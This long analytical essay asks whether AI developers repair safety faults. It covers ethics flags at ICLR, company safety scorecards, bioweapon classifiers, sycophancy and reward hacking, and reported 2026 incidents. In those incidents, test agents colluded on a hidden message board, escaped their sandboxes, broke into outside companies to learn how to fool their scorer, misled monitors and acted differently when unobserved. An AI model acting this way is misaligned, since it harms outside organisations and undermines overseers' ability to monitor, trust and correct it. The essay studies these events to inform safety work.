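A stronger test is whether researchers change their work after someone else points out a problem. ICLR reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the conference publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 of them, nothing related to the concern had changed, and in another 153 the changes were mainly to how the paper discussed it. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as asking people for consent or removing their names from the data.

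Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Adding a paragraph about a harm does not change the research itself.

The 17% may not show how researchers would respond to a serious danger. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so some authors may have reasonably thought it mistaken. The figures also leave out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. The flags covered concerns ranging from privacy to harmful uses, and people might respond differently to a warning that their work could kill someone. Still, Rohin Shah's view depends on researchers changing their work when they learn of a problem, and most of these authors did not.

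### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). An independent panel grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and an optional company survey. The table gives the July 2026 grades of the top three companies.

| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
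| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |

The other six companies all failed on existential safety. Overall, Anthropic received a C+ and the other two a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and OpenAI's as 2.28, each a few hundredths of a point below the next grade, so the letter grades exaggerate some small differences.

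AI Lab Watch, the scorecard that Shah told 80,000 Hours he liked best, is largely the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions companies could take to prevent catastrophe and scored each company on how many it had taken. One category was planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety turns out to be hard. In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 26% in this category, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies 0%. If the scores are roughly right, most of these companies had no public plan for that possibility, which optimists and pessimists disagree about.

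The two scorecards don't agree about who is best prepared. Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI no points for planning, but a year later the company tied for the best grade on existential safety on the other scorecard. OpenAI may have improved, but the scorecards also measure different things. One reader of Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* thought the percentages were guesswork and asked what a score of 50% would mean. Shah valued the attention to detail behind the scores and hoped companies would one day compete to top the list, though he wasn't sure the scorecard had achieved anything yet.

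Scorecards depend on what companies disclose, and companies have become less willing to disclose it. Each year a team at Stanford University scores AI companies on their openness. In 2024, 74% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team had to write the first draft of Anthropic's report itself. A low disclosure score can therefore mean that a company does little about safety or that it doesn't talk about what it does.

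### Precaution before proof

The clearest examples of foresight by companies concern biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as "High" in biology under its safety policy. That level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it turned on the safeguards for that level.

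The companies added safeguards before anyone had used either model to make a weapon, which counts against the claim that companies act only after an accident. But the danger was about as easy to recognize as dangers get, and neither company gave up its product. The safeguards let each company release its model on schedule without breaking its own policy. The episode is compatible with the views of both Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

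The following February, Hong and colleagues published better evidence about the danger in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Like the studies Holden Karnofsky had described, it was slow and expensive and used harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

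The trial makes it less likely that AI models were a great help to novices in mid-2025. It couldn't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. A trained biologist might also get more help from the same models, and newer models might help more too.

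With hindsight, the companies may have added their safeguards before their models needed them. Successful precautions usually come early, and the companies had to decide before the results existed. It would be more worrying if companies now became less careful because of one reassuring trial of old models.

### A safeguard with a hole in it

Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it seems to concern biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that the classifiers had not covered some of the contractors it pays to talk to its models and judge their answers (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 people could use the models without the classifiers from May 2025, when the safeguards began, until April 2026. They produced around 133 million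 exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached the people who would have reviewed it. Outside firms had hired the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks someone who wanted to make a weapon could probably have got such a job.

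Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger. It also said that, given this discovery, it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

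Anthropic had understood the danger and built a reasonable defence, but nobody had checked whether it covered every way in. The company's risk report of February 2026 did not consider the contractors, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, its public account of its precautions, lists outside testing, attack exercises and several channels for staff to report concerns. Anyone who graded the company on its documents in early 2026 would have given it full credit for its filters, even though they were not running on millions of conversations.

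The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders could not have found the gap. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such gap or may not have looked for one, and a method that relies on disclosure makes the more candid company look worse.

A change in the company's rules is harder to defend. Anthropic has a second threshold for models that could help people create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. A model used to cross it if it could "significantly help" such people. By August it had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new standard. Although the old wording was vague and helping an expert is really different from replacing one, the company loosened the rule just as its models approached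 it, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's view.

### Why filters are easier to change than models

Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google has to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements. It has to be safe, but it also has to follow instructions, run quickly and speak many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse on any of the other requirements, so someone has to check them all. Staff are busy, and managers want each new model released as soon as possible.

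A filter outside the model avoids most of this. The company can aim it at particular requests and update it without retraining anything. Shah said this is why Google DeepMind mostly responds to safety problems in released products without changing the model's weights. He added that a filter can't solve every problem.

His account gives an innocent explanation for much of the patching that pessimists complain about. A filter takes effect quickly and can limit the problem while someone works on the model. But it also makes fixing the model less urgent. Once complaints stop, the company has to weigh that repair against many other requirements, and nobody outside can tell whether it still plans to make it.

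Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. They care about safety, but they will make a change only if someone shows them exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin writes that the bottleneck on Shah's team is putting known ideas into practice. The team increasingly needs software engineers who will do the obvious thing. This differs from both Shah's view in 2019 and MIRI's, because the main obstacle is the amount of work every fix takes.

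### Two faults and what became of them

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed its written instructions to the model on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

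OpenAI had begun to reward the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People like agreement, and the new reward weakened another that had limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it scored well and a trial group of users liked it, so managers released it. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage of a release.

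Testers partly saw the problem, but managers overruled them. OpenAI first patched the model with new instructions, then withdrew the update within about a day. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to let such problems block a release. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. This looks like a real repair, although OpenAI measured the results itself.

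It is less clear that OpenAI lost anything by withdrawing the flattering version. Users in the trial had preferred it, so without it they might have spent less time with the company's products and become less loyal. But by then the model was being publicly mocked, and keeping it would have hurt OpenAI too. In August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The restored model was the version from before the April update, or a descendant of it, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. Even so, customers can evidently push a company back towards a trait that its own safety staff want less of.

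Anthropic took longer to deal with reward hacking. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes cheated at programming by writing code that produced the answers needed to pass the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic had traced this to training, which rewarded the model for passing tests. It had made some changes before the release, and it advised customers to add instructions against cheating. In May it reported that its next models cheated this way about two thirds less often.

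In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which showed that cheating in training could have much worse effects. They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. John Wentworth had warned that training could hide faults this way.

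The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. The third seems to work because a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Anthropic said it had begun to use this method for its own models.

The method addresses the reason cheating makes a model malicious, but it doesn't reduce the cheating itself, so whether it is a fix depends on which of the two one considers the fault. Anthropic deserves credit for looking beyond the cheating that customers had noticed and for publishing what it found. But the company had a commercial reason to reduce the cheating anyway, because programmers won't pay for code that only appears to work.

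### A study that could decide between them

In 2020, Bergal suggested looking at whether people in technology correct faults even when doing so hurts their short-term profits. Neither case is quite what she had in mind. Nobody appears to have looked at this for AI companies, but there are now enough public cases to make an attempt possible.

The choice of cases matters most. Researchers should start from faults that outsiders discovered, such as the cheating METR found in OpenAI's o3, because the faults companies choose to announce are mostly ones they handled well. They should include every such fault that meets a written standard. For each, they would establish when the developer learned of it, whether a cheap patch would have satisfied customers, and how much delay or lost sales a proper repair would have caused. Only cases where a patch would have satisfied customers and a proper repair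 meant substantial delay or lost sales can help decide between the two sides.

Two people who didn't know which company was involved would then code each case by the same rule:

| Code | What the developer did within a year |
|---|---|
| Ignored | Changed nothing that outsiders can detect |
| Patched | Changed a filter, an instruction or the wording of a policy, and the fault or a close relative returned |
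| Fixed | Changed the training or design that caused the fault, and an outside test that the developer had not trained on found it rare in the next two models |
| Held back | Delayed or withdrew a product until it had a fix |

Under this rule, the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users would count as held back if outside tests agreed with the company's own. It might still be excluded from the comparison, because public ridicule had made a patch commercially unattractive. Reward hacking in Anthropic's models would be excluded because customers wanted it fixed.

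Shah's view predicts that developers fixed the cause or held back in most of the expensive cases, and more often when the possible harm was worse. MIRI's view predicts that they mostly patched the faults, which then returned in stronger models. Dai would expect the result to depend on how easily a chief executive could understand the fault. Twenty expensive cases would be enough for a first answer. If developers had fixed the cause or held back in 14 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 48% and 85%, which would be hard to reconcile with MIRI's view.

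The researchers should also compare companies with large safety teams to companies with almost none. If both repair expensive faults equally often, ordinary motives are probably enough to get such faults repaired. If only the companies with large safety teams repair them, the optimists of 2019 were describing the effect of the safety movement, not what would happen without it.

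## What AI companies saw and did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. These attacks injured nobody and did little damage, so they were mild failures of the kind Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave expected before severe ones. Both companies published dated accounts, so 2026 is the closest available test of whether developers see a problem, understand it, fix its cause and hold back in the meantime.

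Both companies employ many safety researchers, so what they did in 2026 doesn't show exactly what happens by default. Their oversights are better evidence of that than their precautions, because a company with no safety staff would probably have missed the same things but might have taken none of the same precautions.

### Signals before the attack

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately during training and testing, with little or no access to the internet. In tests of hacking ability, it also switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The table is based on the account OpenAI published on 26 August.

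| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 13–26 May | Left notes for one another on a shared service during training, and reached the internet | One team saw signs of both, around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service during a hacking test | Traced a security alarm to the test; staff on call advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found that agents controlled it, took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of |
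| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | Did not connect the agents with any attack |
| 16–17 July | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and asked it whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alarm, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
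| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack |

Staff saw the agents' message board more than six weeks before the attack and again two weeks before it. But in early July, the people in charge of responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. According to the report, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

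Once the staff on call in June had traced the alarm to a test of hacking ability, they may have thought this innocently explained it, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking. That would be a misjudgement rather than a fear of looking foolish, so it would fit Katja Grace's reading of the smoke experiment better than Eliezer Yudkowsky's. However, the report doesn't record what anyone was thinking.

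In July staff treated the problem as a software fault. They reported the flaw to the software's developer, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests a day later. The agents found another route the day after that. Blocking the first route was sensible, but it left the agents as likely as before to look for a way out.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared a message board, and had detected the board only after the attack. According to OpenAI, some of its staff had detected it earlier, but the knowledge didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests.

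OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. In June, they needed a reason to stop. The company also has AI systems read what its agents write while they work, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had such monitoring before July, but used it mainly on agents that write code for staff and much less in training and tests. As on Shah's team, the bottleneck was putting a known idea into practice.

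### What the agents were after

The hacking test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had trained the models to persist with difficult work, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that cheating and attempts to get around restrictions had become more common as training went on.

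OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

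The two reports differ on the motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had worked out how to produce answers that would look correct. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got those answers, and they hoped records at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it.

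The difference matters because an agent that learns to fool the scorer is working against a method people use to check it, rather than just cheating on one test by stealing an answer. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

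The attack meets the standard Shah arrived at after his 2019 interview, that an AI causes harm while "knowing" its developers don't want it to. It falls short of his 2025 example because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to copy themselves out of the company. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about deceiving anyone, they meant the automated scorer, not people. The agents also wrote their plans in plain language. A patient system of the kind Nick Bostrom described would do neither, so the attack is some evidence that current models are not like that.

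The outsiders spent only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the signals from May or how the company investigated, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The only account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before the attack comes from OpenAI itself.

### What Anthropic had missed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest of which happened in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth incident, from January. According to its later assessment, Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

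All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the partner's systems had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted some of its records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

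Anthropic's first explanation was largely wrong. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

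Anthropic at first closed the case, like a hurried engineer who clears the stored copies of a web page and moves on. It later reopened the case and published the correction, although the new explanation made its model look worse.

The finding also weakens one of Shah's reasons for confidence, that developers or other AI systems can read a model's reasoning and catch deception. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 record, but about half when the model's written reasoning was removed. The excuse that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This is a small example of what people who fear a treacherous turn worry about, a model that answers differently depending on who is watching.

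Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its tests before release. It had warning signs, because it had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since run a simulated version of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a substantial improvement, but the problem is not yet fixed, and Anthropic has not found a single cause. It also warns that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

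Outsiders contributed to nearly all these discoveries, and if they had all kept quiet, Anthropic might still not know about its own incidents. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the work for METR uncovered the January incident. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

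### Precautions before anyone knew

Anthropic was worried about cheating for months before it learned of the incidents. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It threw away three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this, and resumed from an earlier version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this and a larger effort that followed.

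By spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and withdrew more than 10% of the tasks until staff repaired them. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and halted work on most new features.

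There is good evidence that this work dealt with a cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic later tested models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of attempts, while eight of its ordinary models never did.

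Anthropic took these steps before it knew that any of its models had harmed anyone. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists' view, because the work was expensive, customers had not demanded most of it, and it addressed more than the visible symptom. But staff sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use too long. The company also admits that it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. It usually checked only a sample of test records, and only after the tests had been run.

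OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies monitored agents that did useful work for their staff more closely than agents in hacking tests, even though the tests ran without the usual safeguards. Shah had warned in 2025 that a misaligned model could do more harm inside a company than among the public. OpenAI found that its models could be over a hundred times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The public, whom most safety policies had been written to protect, therefore had more protection than Hugging Face did.

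### Who held back

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, for reasons Holden Karnofsky had set out. The change required no sacrifice from the company and came before anyone had noticed an incident. But over the next ten months, Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back several times.

| When | Who | What it held back | Before or after harm | Known cost |
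|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Part of a training run | Before any known harm | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training tasks; most new product features | Before any known harm | About a month; 150 engineers moved |
| July–August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training | After | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its most advanced training | After | Two weeks |
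| September | OpenAI | The strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra | After the July attack, before any known harm by Astra | Fewer customers for those abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Training and most use of its best models | After a second breach | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | A launch planned for October |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | After the summer's incidents, before any by this model | At least six weeks |

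OpenAI's August pause directly followed the attack. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group. OpenAI had judged that Astra crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. The company followed its own rule even though this was inconvenient, which counts against Yudkowsky's view, but under that rule it could still sell the rest of the product.

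The September pause is more revealing because it shows what OpenAI had learned. A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, two months after the company had started strengthening its defences. In June, staff had let a much more serious episode continue, but this time OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

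On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

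GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished product. In late September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before release, which optimists can fairly count in their favour. But it made the decision soon after two embarrassing breaches, when a third would have been very damaging, so the decision may not reflect what the company would have done a year earlier.

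No new incident preceded Anthropic's delay in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in releasing new models, but Lotz and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describe a delay in training.

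Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than a hundred other staff were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling its shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement. Its new shareholders had presumably hoped for rapid growth, which makes the delay more impressive, although the company no longer risked scaring investors away from the sale.

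### Calls for a slower pace

On 31 August Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had recently signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by AI company staff that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The letter asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown but didn't commit any company to one. Mowshowitz reported that many people became far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

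Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the agents at OpenAI had behaved like a fanatical group willing to sacrifice its members. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

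His plan has three parts. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments, since some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first part, which takes away some of its privacy but doesn't slow it down.

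Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and said his company had been discussing the subject for weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This was the closest developers had come to the shared alarm that Shah had counted on in 2019 to make them stop. However, they were only agreeing with an essay, which asked governments to do the most difficult parts.

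Governments were less willing. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back China. Alberto adds that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale, while others thought only a complete stop would be enough. But later that month, a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies encouraged steps like Amodei's.

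Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His position is close to the optimism of 2019, in which each company fixes its own product before release without any need for coordination. This approach offers no protection against a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

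Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause, such as one in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Gleave made a similar argument about waiting for better tools. The argument is reasonable for research on how models become misaligned, but much of what failed in July didn't depend on such research. OpenAI could have arranged years earlier for an alarm to reach someone with the authority and knowledge to stop a test.

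*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei called a complete stop neither possible nor desirable, and wrote that careful choices could make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had asserted this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubted that careful management would be enough for much more capable ones.

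Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and common standards so that a company that takes longer to test its systems doesn't fall behind. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September pause had already put it at a disadvantage. Companies that had just paused evidently thought a small lead mattered, which weakens Shah's argument from self-interest.

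### Mild failures that worked, or warnings that didn't

An optimist can say that events went much as Shah predicted. AI agents deceived and attacked on a small scale before any could do so on a large scale, and they left a written record of their reasons. OpenAI stopped the model responsible, invited outsiders in and changed its procedures. Anthropic searched its own records without any public accusation prompting it, published what it found and then corrected its explanation. By the end of the year, both companies had postponed work they could have gone ahead with. They spent money on addressing the causes of the misbehavior as well as its symptoms, and their newest models seem to behave better.

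A pessimist can describe the same year as a series of missed warnings. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems cheat when training rewards it. OpenAI's staff saw agents secretly cooperating in May, saw worse in June, and restarted the tests in July. They stopped the tests only after another company had been harmed. Two months later a model escaped again. Anthropic overlooked one break-in for seven months. On this reading, everyone survived because the agents were still weak and were only trying to score well, and the developers' care contributed little.

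The pessimists were more right about whether companies would see and understand the problem, because skilled staff at two of the most safety-conscious companies had the relevant records and misread them or didn't look. What happened afterwards supports the optimists more. Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" predicts that an organisation that handled June as badly as OpenAI did would also handle September badly, but OpenAI did not handle September badly.

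The remaining disagreement is about time. OpenAI took 128 days to get from the first sighting of the message board, on about 26 May, to the restart with tested defences on 1 October. That is almost exactly METR's doubling time since 2023 for the length of tasks models can complete, so if the trend held, that length about doubled while OpenAI was dealing with one problem. Taking that long is acceptable while failures are as mild as they were in July. If Amodei is right that a similar swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, developers have time to go through this process perhaps twice.

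The pauses were also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk if it came before models reach critical levels of capability. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension while competitors continue training would be a much greater sacrifice than anything in the table, and better evidence that a company will hold back until it has fixed the problem.

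## How earlier sciences dealt with dangers they could foresee

Rohin Shah said in 2019 that historical case studies could change his mind about how researchers would treat dangerous AI. In several earlier sciences, people worried about a catastrophe before anything had gone wrong, so these cases test foresight more directly than most of what AI companies did in 2026. MIRI asked Katja Grace to study two of these cases to see whether early efforts against an unfamiliar danger ever succeed, and published her reports in 2015.

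### Keeping fission secret

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. Leo Szilard began looking for such a reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. AI Impacts recounts that he patented the idea in 1934, warned the British government that it might lead to enormously powerful bombs, and got the government to accept the patent as a secret by 1936. The patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military in it, though MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, notes that he may have wanted one or the other.

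In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they also suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent.

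News that uranium splits reached New York in January 1939. When Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about his work on fission, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

By mid-March their experiments at Columbia University suggested that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United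 States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr also went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could build a bomb this way or keep the important results secret.

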